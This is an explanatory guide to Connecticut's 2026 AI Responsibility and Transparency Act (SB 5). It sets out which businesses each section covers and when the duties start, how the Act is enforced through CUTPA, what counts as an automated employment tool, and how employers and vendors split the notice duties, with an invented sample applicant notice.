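# Connecticut's AI Responsibility and Transparency Act (SB 5): which businesses it covers and how they prepared for October 1, 2026

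## What the Act is, who enforces it and when each part starts

The Connecticut Artificial Intelligence Responsibility and Transparency Act (the Act) is a 2026 state law that puts separate duties on employers, software vendors, sellers of AI subscriptions, large AI developers, chatbot operators and social media platforms. It began as Senate Bill 5 and became Public Act 26-15. The first duties on businesses took effect on October 1, 2026, and the last take effect in early 2028. The state attorney general enforces most of these duties, mainly through the Connecticut Unfair Trade Practices Act (CUTPA), an older consumer protection statute.

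The 39-section law goes by several names. The Connecticut General Assembly's official text is titled *An Act Concerning Online Safety* (2026). The attorney general's office calls it the CART Act, and the law firm BCLP titled its summary *Connecticut's Online Safety Act* (2026).

Sixteen of those sections regulate private business. The other 23 set up courses, studies, working groups and pilot programs, or govern the state's own use of AI. Most companies can skip them, but section 38 affects vendors that sell to state agencies. Since October 1, 2026, an agency may buy AI only in line with the standards of two state offices, and it must post an impact assessment at least sixty days before it starts using the system.

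### How it passed

Connecticut legislators had been trying to regulate AI for years. Their 2025 bill passed the Senate but failed when Governor Ned Lamont, who feared it would hurt business and innovation in the state, threatened a veto, according to the news outlet CT Mirror (2026). In 2026, Lamont reached a deal on SB 5 with its lead author, Senator James Maroney. The bill included parts of two bills the governor had requested, among them rules on chatbots and on young people's use of social media. The Senate passed it 32 to 4 on April 21, and the House passed it 131 to 17 on May 1. Lamont signed it on May 27.

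Descriptions of the bill written before April 21 may be out of date because the Senate adopted Amendment A that day. The Connecticut General Assembly's amendment text strikes everything after the enacting clause and substitutes new language. According to the Connecticut Office of Legislative Research's *OLR Bill Analysis* (2026), the amendment removed a safe harbor program and the committee bill's provisions on synthetic digital content. It added the rule on embedding origin data in generated media and the whole social media section. It also changed the definitions and the provisions on subscriptions, frontier developers, AI companions and employment decisions.

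The Connecticut General Assembly's official history of the bill still shows the committee bill's statement of purpose, which includes an Artificial Intelligence Policy Office and a clause making certain uses of automated employment processes a discriminatory practice. The enacted Act creates no such office, and it addresses discrimination by denying employers a defense instead. A memorandum written before April 21 may therefore describe rules that never became law.

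### Who must do what, and when

Each regime in the Act sets its own covered persons, start date and any threshold, and no general clause defines which companies the Act covers. A hospital that ranks job applicants with software and also runs a patient chatbot has to check separately whether each use is covered, and it may find that only one is.

| Sections | Covered business | Started October 1, 2026 | Starts later |
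|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Subscription-based providers: persons doing business in the state who offer consumers a product using AI under a paid subscription | Written notice of key terms, and the consumer's written acceptance, before any sign-up, renewal or charge | Nothing further |
| 2 | Frontier developers: persons doing business in the state who train, or intend to train, a broad general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations | Ban on policies and contracts that penalize whistleblowers; notice of rights to staff who handle serious risks | January 1, 2027: anonymous reporting process, for developers with annual revenue above $500 million |
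| 4–6 | Operators of AI companions: human-like conversational systems that can sustain a relationship across interactions | Nothing | January 1, 2027: crisis protocols, disclosure that the companion is not human, protections for minors |
| 7–12 | Developers (makers) and deployers (usually employers) of automated employment tools: software whose output is a substantial factor in decisions such as hiring or dismissal | Definitions and enforcement rules, but no notices yet | October 1, 2027: notices to applicants and employees; information from developer to deployer |
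| 13–14 | Employers under existing anti-discrimination law | Use of an automated employment tool is no defense to a complaint; bias testing may count as evidence | Nothing further |
| 15 | Covered providers: makers of publicly accessible image, audio or video generators with more than one million users a month | Embedded data that lets people check whether media came from the generator | Nothing further |
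| 26 | Employers that send the state Labor Department a WARN notice, the advance notice of a plant closing or mass layoff under federal law | Disclosure of whether the layoffs relate to AI or another technological change | Nothing further |
| 39 | Platforms that, as a significant part of their service, recommend media that users post or share | Nothing | January 1, 2028: limits on personalized feeds and notifications for minors, health warnings; March 1, 2028: first annual disclosure |

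Every section opens with an effective date in parentheses, but the duties in it may start later. Sections 8, 9 and 10, on notices about employment tools, have an effective date of October 1, 2026, but their duties apply only to tools that a business deploys on or after October 1, 2027. An employer that used software to score applicants in November 2026 therefore owed them no notice under section 10.

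Sections 7 to 12 had some effect in the year before the notices were due, because sections 13 and 14 applied at once and use section 7's definition of an automated employment tool. An employer facing a discrimination complaint over a November decision therefore could not defend itself by pointing to the software.

Section 2's ban on retaliatory policies applied from October 1, 2026, but the largest developers had until January 1, 2027 to set up an anonymous reporting process. Section 39 takes effect on January 1, 2028, and each platform must publish figures for the preceding calendar year by March 1, 2028. The first disclosure will therefore cover 2027 and will have to count parental consents and default settings, even though the section required neither that year.

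Official notices do not always distinguish between these dates. The Connecticut Attorney General's *Rights and Requirements Related to New and Updated Privacy Laws* (2026), a public notice dated September 16, listed the chatbot rules and the employer's written notice among the rights that begin on October 1.

### Doing business in the state

Four of the Act's definitions cover only a person "doing business in the state", a phrase the Act does not define. These are the definitions of subscription-based provider, frontier developer, developer of an employment tool and deployer of an employment tool.

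The other regimes apply without it, mostly based on where the user is. Sections 4 to 6 cover an operator of AI companions if someone uses the companion for personal purposes within the state. Section 39 covers a platform if it has users there. Section 15 applies to generators open to "consumers", which the section defines as Connecticut residents. A California company with no office, staff or bank account in Connecticut therefore has little basis for arguing that its location exempts it from these three regimes.

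Where the phrase "doing business in the state" does appear, the case law gives only indirect help. The Connecticut General Assembly's *Chapter 735a*, the official text of CUTPA with notes on court decisions, defines trade and commerce as the advertising, offering, sale or distribution of goods and services "in this state". The notes to that definition list no ruling on "doing business in the state". In the nearest case, the Appellate Court held that a contract for software that the buyer installed and used entirely outside Connecticut was not trade "in this state". The Connecticut Supreme Court later reversed the judgment, so the case offers an out-of-state seller little support. Its facts were also the reverse of the usual ones under the Act, where the customer or job applicant is in Connecticut.

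CUTPA also uses similar words in its rule on where a plaintiff may sue. Justia's *2020 Connecticut General Statutes* (2020), a reprint of the code, lists the district where a party resides, has its principal place of business, "or is doing business". If doing business is an alternative to having a principal place of business in the district, it must require less. A court need not apply that reading outside the venue rule, but it fits CUTPA's instruction that courts read the statute as remedial, which generally means broadly.

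However, the Office of Legislative Research's analysis describes section 1 as applying to "in-state providers". Read literally, that would exempt every AI company based elsewhere, no matter how many Connecticut residents it charges. It is hard to believe the legislature meant this, and the phrase is a staff paraphrase that does not appear in the statute.

A company that bills Connecticut residents for an AI product, or ranks applicants for jobs in Connecticut, should probably assume that the phrase fits. It is less clear whether it fits a vendor whose only link to the state is an Ohio customer that recruits in Connecticut, or an employer with a single remote worker in Hartford. For frontier developers, the phrase describes the company rather than the training run, so a developer that sells in Connecticut doesn't avoid it by having its data centers in Texas.

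### Size, and the privacy law that started the same day

The Act contains no general small-business exemption, although CT Mirror reported that several Republicans said during the House debate that changes to the bill had met many of their worries about small firms. It sets three numerical thresholds: one million monthly users for covered providers, 10^26 operations for frontier developers, and $500 million in revenue for the reporting process. Section 26 also has an indirect size threshold, because federal law requires only larger employers to give WARN notices. Sections 4 to 12 and section 39 apply regardless of headcount or revenue, so a five-person firm that lets software rank its applicants is a deployer, just as a large insurer is.

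Section 1 has no size test either. However, Wiggin and Dana's *2026 Legislative Session* (2026), a law firm advisory, lists another AI subscription rule in section 46 of Public Act 26-100, with the same start date and a threshold of one million users. LexBlog's *Connecticut Extends AI Regulation to Subscriptions* (2026) and the trade publication Subscription Insider both describe the subscription requirement as including that threshold. A small seller needs to know how the two rules fit together before it can tell whether it is covered.

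Businesses that expect an exemption may be thinking of the Connecticut Data Privacy Act, which has general thresholds. According to Recording Law's online legal guide, *Connecticut AI Laws and Regulation (2026)*, recent amendments cut the privacy law's main threshold from 100,000 consumers to 35,000 and extended it to any business that processes sensitive data or sells personal data. A company below those thresholds can fall outside the privacy law and still be covered by the Act. Section 7 of the Act uses the privacy statutes' definition of "personal data" but not their thresholds.

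Senate Bill 4, now Public Act 26-64, adds to the confusion because it passed in the same session as a companion to Senate Bill 5, and parts of it also began on October 1. Titled *An Act Concerning Consumer Privacy and Protection* (Connecticut General Assembly, 2026), it amends the privacy law and adds separate rules. It covers data brokers, facial recognition in shops, genetic data, the sale of precise location data and surveillance pricing, in which a seller uses a customer's personal data to adjust prices. It does not contain the Act's rules on hiring tools, AI subscriptions or chatbots.

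The attorney general's September notice covered both the Act and the privacy law. It closed with a reminder that some Connecticut businesses fall outside the privacy law because of its thresholds and industry exemptions. That is accurate but has no bearing on the Act, and a small employer reading quickly could think neither law applies to it. Dates under Senate Bill 4 also need care. Wiggin and Dana place the surveillance pricing ban in Public Act 26-100 and give its start date as February 1, 2027.

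### CUTPA and the bar on private suits

CUTPA, enacted in 1973, prohibits unfair or deceptive trade practices. Ordinarily, someone has to prove that a practice was unfair or deceptive. To judge unfairness, Connecticut courts weigh whether the practice offends public policy, whether it is immoral or unscrupulous, and whether it causes substantial injury. The Act makes this proof unnecessary for the duties in sections 1, 5, 6, 8 to 11, 15 and 39 by declaring any breach an unfair or deceptive practice. For example, if a seller charged a Connecticut subscriber without first getting written acceptance, the attorney general would not need to show that anyone was deceived or harmed. Connecticut has tied statutes to CUTPA in this way for decades. Wiggin and Dana count more than 109 earlier ones, including statutes on odometer tampering and anthracite coal sales.

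Section 42-110o of the Connecticut General Statutes allows a penalty of up to $5,000 for each wilful violation, meaning one where the person knew or should have known that the conduct was unlawful. "Should have known" is not a high bar, because the statute is published and client memoranda about it circulated over the summer. A court can also order a company to stop, and Justia's *2023 Connecticut General Statutes* (2023) gives the penalty for breaching such an order as up to $25,000 per violation. The maximum total penalty also depends on how a court counts violations. A faulty sign-up page that wilfully left 400 subscribers without proper notice could bring a penalty of up to $5,000 if the court counted it as one violation, or up to $2 million if it counted each subscriber separately.

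Sections 1, 5, 12 and 15 of the Act rule out private lawsuits in three ways. They reserve enforcement to the attorney general, make section 42-110g of the general statutes inapplicable and deny any private right of action. Section 42-110g normally lets anyone who loses money or property through an unfair practice sue for damages, individually or in a class action, and courts may add punitive damages and attorneys' fees. For a company with many customers and a small, uniform defect in its paperwork, the class action is usually the larger danger. Wiggin and Dana take the repetition as a sign that legislators excluded private suits deliberately. The firm counts twelve CUTPA provisions of this kind after the 2026 session, up from four before it, and concludes that the main enforcement risk for these businesses is now the attorney general's office. That office may also give businesses time to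 correct early violations involving employment notices before it sues.

The bar applies only to breaches of the Act's own duties. A customer who lost money because a seller clearly deceived them about a product could presumably still sue under CUTPA's general prohibition, without relying on the Act.

The bar on private suits also varies between sections. Section 6, on minors and AI companions, reserves enforcement to the attorney general but omits the other two clauses. Because section 5 has all three, a plaintiff's lawyer might argue that the omission allows private suits, but the word "solely" in section 6 makes that argument difficult. Section 39, on social media, has none of the three clauses, so Wiggin and Dana list its rules as open to enforcement by others. That would make them the only part of the Act under which platforms face private CUTPA suits, starting in 2028. Plaintiffs would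 still have to show a loss of money or property, which may be difficult when the feed they complain about is free.

Three of the business provisions are not enforced through CUTPA. Section 2 has its own penalty of up to $1,000 per violation, which the attorney general collects in the Hartford superior court, along with the state's costs if the state wins. The court can also issue injunctions, which the Act forbids staying during an appeal. These are probably the stronger remedy, because the penalty is trivial for a developer with revenue above $500 million. Sections 13 and 14 amend the state's anti-discrimination statutes, under which workers and applicants can bring their own complaints, and the bar on private suits does not apply to those complaints. Section 26, on layoff notices, states no penalty.

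## Which hiring and personnel tools the Act covers

The Act's notice duties for employers, and its rule that software is no defense to a discrimination complaint, apply only when the software is an automated employment tool. Section 7 defines that term, under the longer name "automated employment-related decision technology". In the enacted text from the Connecticut General Assembly, a product meets the definition only if all of these conditions hold:

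1. It processes personal data.
2. It uses computation to generate an output.
3. There is an employment-related decision.
4. The output is a substantial factor in that decision.
5. No exclusion applies.
6. The decision concerns an individual in Connecticut.

Most of these conditions depend on how an employer uses the product, so the same program can be an automated employment tool at one company but not at another.

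### Personal data and a computed output

Section 7 uses the state privacy law's definition of "personal data." As passed in 2022, that law defined the term as information linked or reasonably linkable to an identifiable individual, excluding de-identified and publicly available information. A résumé, test answers and a log of one warehouse worker's scans all qualify. A program that drafts job advertisements or averages an industry's salaries from anonymous figures does not process personal data, so it falls outside Section 7's definition of a covered tool.

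Almost any computed output can bring a hiring tool under the Act. Section 7 gives predictions, rankings and scores as examples and ends its list with "other information". It does not require the tool to be AI. The omission looks deliberate, because sections 1 and 4, on subscriptions and AI companions, rely on the definition of artificial intelligence in section 17, while section 7 does not mention it. A keyword filter from 2005 that rejects every nursing application without a license number can therefore qualify as easily as a language model.

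The law firm Proskauer advises employers to look at what a tool does, whether or not the vendor markets it as AI. *Frances Green Authors Article in Databird Business Journal*, a notice from the law firm Epstein Becker Green, is less helpful. It describes the covered technology as "any AI-driven tool", and an employer who took that literally would never check an old filter that isn't marketed as AI.

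General-purpose chatbots can qualify too. In *Connecticut Passes Law Significantly Regulating Use of AI in Employment*, a client alert from the law firm Littler, King and Ray think the definition is aimed at predictive software but expect a broad reading that includes generative AI. The Act's wording supports the broad reading. If a recruiter pastes twelve résumés into a chatbot and interviews the three people it recommends, the employer has put an automated employment tool into use, even if the chatbot's maker never offered it for hiring.

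### Which decisions count

For the Act to apply, the employer's decision must be based on the person's data and must concern hiring, promotion, discipline, discharge, renewal of employment, selection for training or an apprenticeship, or the person's tenure or terms, privileges or conditions of employment. New York City's Local Law 144, an earlier rule on hiring software, covers only hiring, promotion and screening, according to Mintz's *Connecticut is the Latest State to Pass AI Legislation Impacting Employers* (2026). An employer that has checked its software against the New York rule still has to review the tools it uses for discipline, discharge and training.

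The enacted list does not include recruiting, although Holland & Knight (2026) and Constangy, in *Connecticut's new AI law creates compliance obligations for employers*, both put "recruit" on it. The word comes from the committee version of the bill, which the Connecticut Office of Legislative Research (2026) described in early April. That version also listed many example tools, including software that aims job advertisements at selected groups, searches résumés for particular terms, or analyzes faces or voices in online interviews.

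The legislature removed both the examples and the reference to recruiting. Removing the examples probably changed little, because a résumé screener that rejects someone affects a hiring decision under any ordinary meaning of the words. Removing recruiting matters more because it was one of the decisions that triggered the rules, so a tool that only chooses who sees a job advertisement is probably outside the Act.

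Section 7 of the Act excludes nonmaterial changes only for job tasks, responsibilities, hours and work assignments. It has no such exclusion for pay or discipline, so a $50 bonus or a first written warning can count. Other summaries make the list sound narrower. *Connecticut’s New AI Law Mandates Disclosure of Automated Employment-Related Decision Technology* (Evans, Ghavi and colleagues, 2026) describes the covered decisions as "material" ones, and Workforce Bulletin, Epstein Becker Green's employment blog, refers to a material change in employment terms.

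### When an output is a substantial factor

An output is a substantial factor if it "meaningfully alters the outcome" of the decision. The Act does not explain those words, and Proskauer expects employers to have questions about them until Connecticut regulators give guidance. Earlier drafts give some help, because the legislature had looser tests available:

| Version | What counted |
|---|---|
| Committee version of Senate Bill 5 | An output that affects the outcome and is more than a trivial factor |
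| Early draft amendment to Senate Bill 5 | An output that an employer uses to "make, guide or assist in making" a decision |
| Senate Bill 435, a labor bill of the same session | A factor that helps in making the decision and can alter its outcome |
| The Act | A factor that meaningfully alters the outcome |

The early amendment is a Connecticut General Assembly (2026) draft, and a later-numbered Connecticut General Assembly (2026) draft contains the final wording. The description of Senate Bill 435 comes from the Connecticut Office of Legislative Research (2026). *SB 5 in Five*, from the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, similarly describes Connecticut's test as narrower than the one in Colorado's 2024 AI law, which covered systems that "assist" in a decision or are "capable of altering" it.

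The enacted wording suggests asking whether anyone's result would have been different if the employer had decided without the software. For example, if an employer interviews the ten highest-ranked candidates, moving a candidate from fourth place to third changes nothing for her, but moving her from eleventh to tenth gives her an interview that someone else would have had.

Some published guidance still applies the looser test. Mondaq's *Connecticut Enacts Comprehensive AI Legislation* defines a substantial factor as one that assists in the decision and can alter it, a definition that nearly every score a recruiter glances at would meet.

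Another disagreement concerns the phrase "materially influence." According to Schwartz (2026), in *AI Bill Passes General Assembly; Broad Workforce Bill Follows*, a tool counts if its output either is a substantial factor in a decision or materially influences one. The summary in ArentFox Schiff's *Connecticut Takes Aim at AI in Employment Decisions With SB 5* has the same structure. But section 7 requires the output to be "a substantial factor used to make or materially influence" the decision, which most naturally means that the output has to alter the outcome in both cases. A score that a recruiter takes seriously but that never changes who gets the job would therefore be covered under Schwartz's reading but not under the natural reading of the statute.

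Even on the stricter reading, "materially influence" extends the Act from software that makes the decision itself, such as by automatically rejecting applicants, to software that sends a recommendation to a manager, who then decides.

An employer must give an applicant or employee written notice before making a decision, but can find out only afterward whether the tool's output changed the outcome. The employer therefore has to classify the tool by its expected effect across a whole group of applicants, rather than by whether it changed a particular person's result.

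### Résumé rankers and human review

Software that scores job applicants is an automated employment tool if a recruiter uses the scores to decide which résumés to read. For example, if 300 people apply for a job in New Haven and the recruiter opens only the 40 résumés with the highest scores, the other 260 applicants are rejected because of their scores, even though a person makes the final choice. Some of those 260 might have succeeded if the recruiter had read their résumés. The same product would fall outside the definition if the scoring feature were on by default but nobody looked at the scores or sorted by them, because the scores could not then alter a decision.

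The harder case is a recruiter who reads all 300 résumés with the ranking on the screen. The employer can argue that a person judged every applicant on the merits and that the software only changed the order of reading. But section 7 lists rankings and scores as examples of substantial factors, and a recruiter who sees a score of 92 before opening a résumé may well read it more generously, which could decide who gets the job in a close contest.

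This ranker is probably an automated employment tool too, unless the employer can show that the recruiter's choices do not depend on the scores. The employer would also have to explain why it pays for a ranker that doesn't affect who gets hired. The best evidence would be records showing that the recruiter made each choice before seeing the ranking.

Law firms differ on how much human review matters to whether a tool is covered. Workforce Bulletin goes furthest, telling employers that the law does not cover programs that simply collect data for analysis or decisions by their own staff. That is right for an online application form, but wrong for software that ranks applicants if "analysis" includes reading the software's scores, because the words "materially influence" were meant for decisions that people make.

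The change between drafts supports this. The early draft amendment excluded ordinary software that did not "make" the decision, so a spreadsheet that only influenced a manager could be excluded. The enacted version excludes software only if it neither makes nor materially influences the decision.

Proskauer takes a middle position. It says employers must establish how human decision-makers use a tool's output, among other facts, and it expects the answer to vary from case to case. Schwartz recommends human review of high-stakes decisions but warns, when discussing discrimination claims, that it creates no safe harbor. K&L Gates says in *Connecticut Passes Legislation Regulating the Use of AI in Employment Decisions* (2026) that oversight works best when reviewers understand the tool's limits and have the authority to override it. None of the three treats a manager's signature as an exemption,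 and sections 7 to 12 contain no such exemption.

Sections 7 to 12 do not require human review either. Moore & Van Allen's *Connecticut Joins the AI Hiring Law Wave* lists an appeal with human review among the Act's features, but these sections give applicants no appeal. Review affects coverage only because a thorough reviewer may reach the same result without the software, while one who approves the list in two minutes almost certainly does not.

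### Spreadsheets, dashboards and scheduling bots

Section 7 has three product exclusions. The first covers a list of ordinary software, including word processors, spreadsheets, calculators and databases. The second covers systems that an employer uses in a way "incidental" to the decision, and the third covers purely descriptive, diagnostic or statistical information.

The Act excludes ordinary software only "insofar as" the software does not make or materially influence an employment-related decision. Many summaries omit this condition. Ogletree Deakins, ArentFox Schiff and Fisher Phillips, in *Connecticut Employers Need to Prepare for New Workplace AI Law*, all describe spreadsheets as excluded without any condition. Holland & Knight gives the older condition, which excludes a spreadsheet as long as it does not itself make the decision.

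A sales manager might keep a spreadsheet with a formula that combines each person's sales, attendance and customer ratings into a year-end bonus. The spreadsheet processes personal data, and the formula's output is the amount each person gets. The employer's best argument against coverage is that section 7 does not mention pay. The state's anti-discrimination statute, which section 13 of the Act amends, lists "compensation" separately from terms, conditions and privileges of employment, so one could infer that "terms" on its own does not include pay.

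That inference is weak. Pay is the most basic term of a job, and Proskauer includes compensation among the decisions employers should check. The spreadsheet is an automated employment tool when it sets the bonuses. Because of the words "insofar as," the same file can be outside the Act when the manager uses it as a phone list. The case is also different when a formula only calculates a commission from a rate the parties already agreed to in a contract.

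The exclusion for descriptive information has two conditions. The information must be purely descriptive, diagnostic or statistical, and the employer must not rely on it to make or materially influence a decision. Proskauer, ArentFox Schiff, and King and Ray mention only the first condition. A dashboard that counts each employee's absences is purely descriptive, but the exclusion no longer applies if a manager uses those counts to decide whom to dismiss.

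These two exclusions therefore cannot exempt a tool that meets the main definition. Each applies only if the tool's output does not materially influence a decision, and an output that meaningfully alters a decision also materially influences it. The exclusions mostly confirm for employers that software outside the main definition is not covered.

The exclusion for incidental use puts an interview-scheduling bot outside the Act. The bot reads a candidate's name and availability, checks the interviewer's calendar and offers three times. It processes personal data and computes an output, but the interview time does not affect who gets the job.

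A small change in settings can bring a scheduling bot under the Act. If the bot drops candidates who do not reply within 48 hours, or asks whether they can work weekends and rejects anyone who says no, it is screening applicants. Schwartz suggests telling applicants when a scheduler that seems human is automated. That is sensible practice, but section 9 requires the disclosure only for automated employment tools, which do not include bots that only book interviews.

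The Act does not appear to cover software that assigns existing staff to ordinary weekly shifts, because section 7 excludes decisions "with respect to" scheduling and planning. Fisher Phillips nevertheless lists scheduling algorithms among the tools that could be covered, and ArentFox Schiff lists workforce scheduling systems.

They may be right about a program that cuts someone from forty hours a week to twelve. The Act separately excludes "nonmaterial" changes in hours, which implies that it covers material ones. If every decision about hours were a scheduling decision, the legislature would have had no reason to mention hours separately.

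### Productivity monitoring that leads to discipline

The same clause also excludes decisions made with respect to "productivity monitoring", but the limits of this exception are less clear. Suppose a warehouse uses software that turns each worker's scans into a weekly score, and a supervisor issues a written warning to a worker who scores below 80 for three weeks. The software processes personal data and computes an output, discipline is on the Act's list of decisions, and the supervisor would not have issued the warning without the score, so the tool is covered unless the exception applies.

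There is a good textual argument that the exception applies. The exception removes "any such decision", which refers back to decisions to hire, promote, discipline, discharge and so on. The legislature must therefore have meant to exclude some listed decisions that are connected with monitoring, and a warning for a low productivity score is the obvious candidate. If the exception removed only choices about how to monitor people, it might remove nothing, because those choices do not look like employment-related decisions.

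But being monitored is itself a condition of employment. An employer that puts one remote worker under keystroke logging, or raises one person's target, has made a decision about that person's conditions of employment, and the exception excludes that decision from the Act. The exception therefore has an effect even if it does not cover discipline. On this view, the supervisor's warning concerns the worker's performance, and the monitoring only supplied the evidence.

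The narrower reading also avoids some strange results. Low output is a common reason for discipline, so the broad reading would exempt a large share of the disciplinary decisions the Act expressly lists. Because the exception names workplace health and safety in the same phrase, the broad reading would also let an employer use software to choose whom to dismiss for safety violations without telling anyone.

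K&L Gates supports the narrower reading, listing productivity tools "used for discipline or termination decisions" among the systems the law may cover. The firm was quoting a committee version that the legislature had already replaced, but that version contained the same exception for productivity monitoring, so the error does not affect this point. *Connecticut Regulates AI in Employment Decision Making*, published by CBIA, the state's main business association, also includes productivity tools when they materially influence personnel decisions. Neither source explains why the exception would not apply to these tools. Ogletree Deakins and Evans and colleagues repeat the exception without discussing discipline.

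The narrower reading is better, although a court could reasonably disagree. An employer should treat the warehouse software as an automated employment tool once its scores lead to warnings or dismissals. The Act does not cover the software if the supervisor uses the scores only to move people between packing lines for an afternoon, because that is a nonmaterial change in work assignments.

### Applicants and employers outside Connecticut

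Section 7 sets three geographical limits on the Act. The deployer must do business in the state and deploy the tool "in the state", and the decision must concern "an individual in the state". Proskauer says the notice duties extend to employers that have employees in Connecticut or accept job applications from Connecticut residents. Seward & Kissel, in *Connecticut Enacts New AI Law Impacting Employers*, interpret the Act more narrowly, saying it does not purport to regulate conduct outside Connecticut and reaches only employers that do business and deploy the tool there.

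One argument for Proskauer's reading is that hiring software usually runs on distant servers, and "deploy" means only to put a tool into use. If an applicant in Hartford answers a chatbot's questions at home, the employer has arguably put the chatbot into use there. The strict reading would also make the Act easy to avoid, because a manufacturer with a plant in Waterbury could run the ranker from its personnel office in New Jersey and have no duties under the Act to its Connecticut applicants.

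Seward & Kissel's reading gives effect to each phrase. The words "an individual in the state" already require that the decision affect someone in Connecticut. If that effect were enough to make the deployment "in the state", the phrase "in the state" would add nothing to the definition of deployer. Receiving an application is also weak evidence that a company does business in a state. A firm that posts a vacancy online and gets one résumé from Hartford may never have sold anything in Connecticut or paid anyone there. Courts also generally presume that a state legislature is regulating conduct within its own borders unless it makes a wider aim clear.

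Seward & Kissel have the stronger case for an employer whose only link to Connecticut is an incoming application. Proskauer's approach is more convincing for an employer that already does business in the state, because Connecticut applicants shouldn't lose their notice over where a personnel office is located. The same reasoning applies to an outside recruiter. Evans and colleagues say deployers are generally employers or their agents, so a Boston staffing agency that regularly ranks candidates for a Hartford hospital may itself be a deployer.

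The Act also leaves unclear who counts as an individual in the state. LexBlog substitutes "a Connecticut resident", but section 1 of the Act defines "consumer" as a resident, and section 7 does not use that term. The difference matters for commuters. A New Yorker who works every day in a Stamford office is an individual in Connecticut during working hours, and it would be odd for a law about workplaces to exclude him because he lives in another state.

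Sections 9 and 10 add another ambiguity by referring to an "employee or applicant for employment in the state". There, "in the state" could describe the job or the person applying for it. The likely results in some common situations are:

| Situation | Likely result | What decides it |
|---|---|---|
| Staff in Dallas rank Connecticut applicants for jobs in the company's Stamford office | Covered | The company does business in Connecticut, and the people and jobs are there |
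| An Ohio retailer with no Connecticut business ranks a Hartford resident for a remote job | Probably not covered | Whether accepting an application is "doing business in the state" |
| The same retailer hires her, and software scores later lead to her dismissal | Unclear, but more likely covered | Whether one remote employee is enough to be "doing business in the state" |
| A New Haven employer ranks a Massachusetts resident for a job in New Haven | Unclear | The job is in Connecticut, but the applicant may never have been "in the state" |
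| A Hartford insurer ranks a Hartford resident for a job in Boston | An automated employment tool, but the notice duty is unclear | Whether "in the state" in section 10 describes the job or the applicant |

An employer that advertises nationally may find it cheaper to give every applicant the notice than to sort them by location. A remote applicant may move between applying and the decision without the employer knowing.

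## How employers and software vendors divide the notice duties

From October 1, 2027, an employer that uses an automated employment tool to score or rank people must give them written notice before making a decision about them. If the tool also converses with them, the employer must disclose that too. An employer that bought the tool may not know how it works, so section 8 of the Act requires the vendor to supply the information the notices need. The section also lets the two companies transfer the employer's duties to the vendor by contract.

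### Disclosing that a person is dealing with software

Section 9 covers tools "intended to interact" with an employee or applicant. The employer must ensure that each person who interacts with such a tool is told about it in plain language. The Act does not define "interact", but Evans and colleagues give the example of natural-language conversation with human-like replies, which fits a chatbot that screens applicants by text message. A tool that ranks résumés after the applicant submits a form probably does not interact with anyone, so the employer would have to give only the written notice.

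The disclosure need not be in writing, so a recorded voice could give it at the start of a telephone screening. Section 9 doesn't specify when the employer must give it, but the employer has to disclose that the person "is interacting" with the tool, so a message after the conversation would come too late. In *Connecticut's AI Responsibility and Transparency Act*, Schwartz (2026) advised employers to change their application screens, email and text templates, and recruiters' talking points.

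An employer can skip the disclosure if a reasonable person would find it obvious that they are interacting with an automated employment tool. Knowing that no human is present is not enough. An applicant who records video answers to on-screen questions knows that nobody is on the other end, but she may assume that a recruiter will watch the recording, not that software will score it. Under the enacted wording, the employer should therefore make the disclosure. ArentFox Schiff describe the exception more loosely, as covering exchanges that are self-evidently automated, which would let the employer stay silent.

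LexBlog adds that the disclosure is required whether or not the tool is a substantial factor in a decision. This is confusing because software whose output is never a substantial factor is not an automated employment tool. For example, a chatbot that only answers applicants' questions about parking and benefits needs no disclosure under section 9.

### The written notice, with a sample

Section 10 requires the employer to give the employee or applicant a written notice before it makes the decision. In the enacted text from the Connecticut General Assembly, the notice must disclose:

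1. that the employer has deployed an automated employment tool;
2. the tool's purpose and the nature of the decision;
3. the tool's trade name;
4. which categories of data about the person the tool will use, and how it will assess them in reaching a decision;
5. the sources of that data;
6. contact information for the employer.

The Connecticut Office of Legislative Research introduces this list with the words "if the decision is not adverse", but Section 10 has no such condition, and an employer could not apply one before making its decision. People are entitled to the notice whether or not they get the job.

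According to Robinson Cole's *Using AI in Recruiting, Hiring or Other Employment Decisions* (2026), a law firm article, the Act does not specify when in the decision process the notice duty arises, and regulations may settle it. Sections 7 to 12 do not direct any agency to write regulations, so employers could wait a long time for them. But the text already requires notice before the decision that the tool affects. A recruiter who reads only the highest-scoring résumés has rejected everyone else by then, perhaps weeks before anyone gets an offer, so a notice sent with the interview invitations would reach none of the people rejected. The safest place for the notice is on the application form, above the submit button.

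Existing staff need a different routine, because a warehouse that disciplines workers over productivity scores can hardly send a new notice just before each warning. Section 10 does not forbid a single notice that covers several later decisions, so the employer could notify every worker when it starts using the software and again whenever the software's purpose or data changes. A handbook line about "automated tools" would not be enough, because it would omit the software's trade name, the data and the sources.

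Here is how an invented manufacturer, Brass City Fittings, might word the notice for PickList, an invented résumé ranker that it licenses from a vendor called Elmfield Software:

> **How we use software to review applications**
>
> Brass City Fittings has deployed an automated employment-related decision technology called PickList. We use it to help decide which applicants for machine operator to interview. PickList compares your work history, education, licenses and skills with the requirements in our job posting and gives your application a score from 0 to 100. It takes this information only from your résumé and your answers on our application form. Our recruiter reads the 40 applications with the highest scores and normally does not read the rest. You can reach our personnel office at 203-555-0142.

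The sentence about the 40 applications is there because item 4 covers how the data is used "in reaching a decision," not just how the software computes a score. A notice saying only that PickList "supports our recruiters" would probably fail that item.

Brass City knows what its recruiter does with the scores, but it may not know whether PickList compares résumés with the job posting or with the résumés of people the company hired before, or whether it looks up applicants in other sources. If the vendor has been vague about this, the notice may be false. Schwartz recommended that lawyers check that the listed data is accurate and doesn't inadvertently signal a protected characteristic or a proxy for one.

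The notice requirement doesn't include consent and, as LexBlog points out, the Act gives people no right to opt out, although other laws do. An employer that hires in several states therefore can't rely on one state's form for all of them. Davis Polk's *Connecticut enacts sweeping AI legislation addressing multiple AI applications and use cases* compares the states' rules. California requires a notice before use that describes the tool's logic, its intended output and the right to opt out. Colorado requires an explanation of the tool's role within 30 days after an adverse outcome. Connecticut requires more detail before the decision, including the product's trade name, but nothing after it.

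### What the vendor has to supply

Under section 8, the developer must give the employer "all information that such deployer requires" for the two notices. For PickList, that means the categories of data, their sources and the scoring method. The developer does not have to provide source code or bias test results, because neither notice has to include them.

King and Ray, like ArentFox Schiff, see a gap because the Act does not list any information that vendors must create or keep, so what an employer needs may not exist when it asks. Robinson Cole reads the duty as covering whatever information the vendor has. The Act's wording is stricter on vendors, since the duty depends on what the employer requires and has no exception for missing records. A company that sells a résumé ranker can reasonably be expected to know what data the ranker reads.

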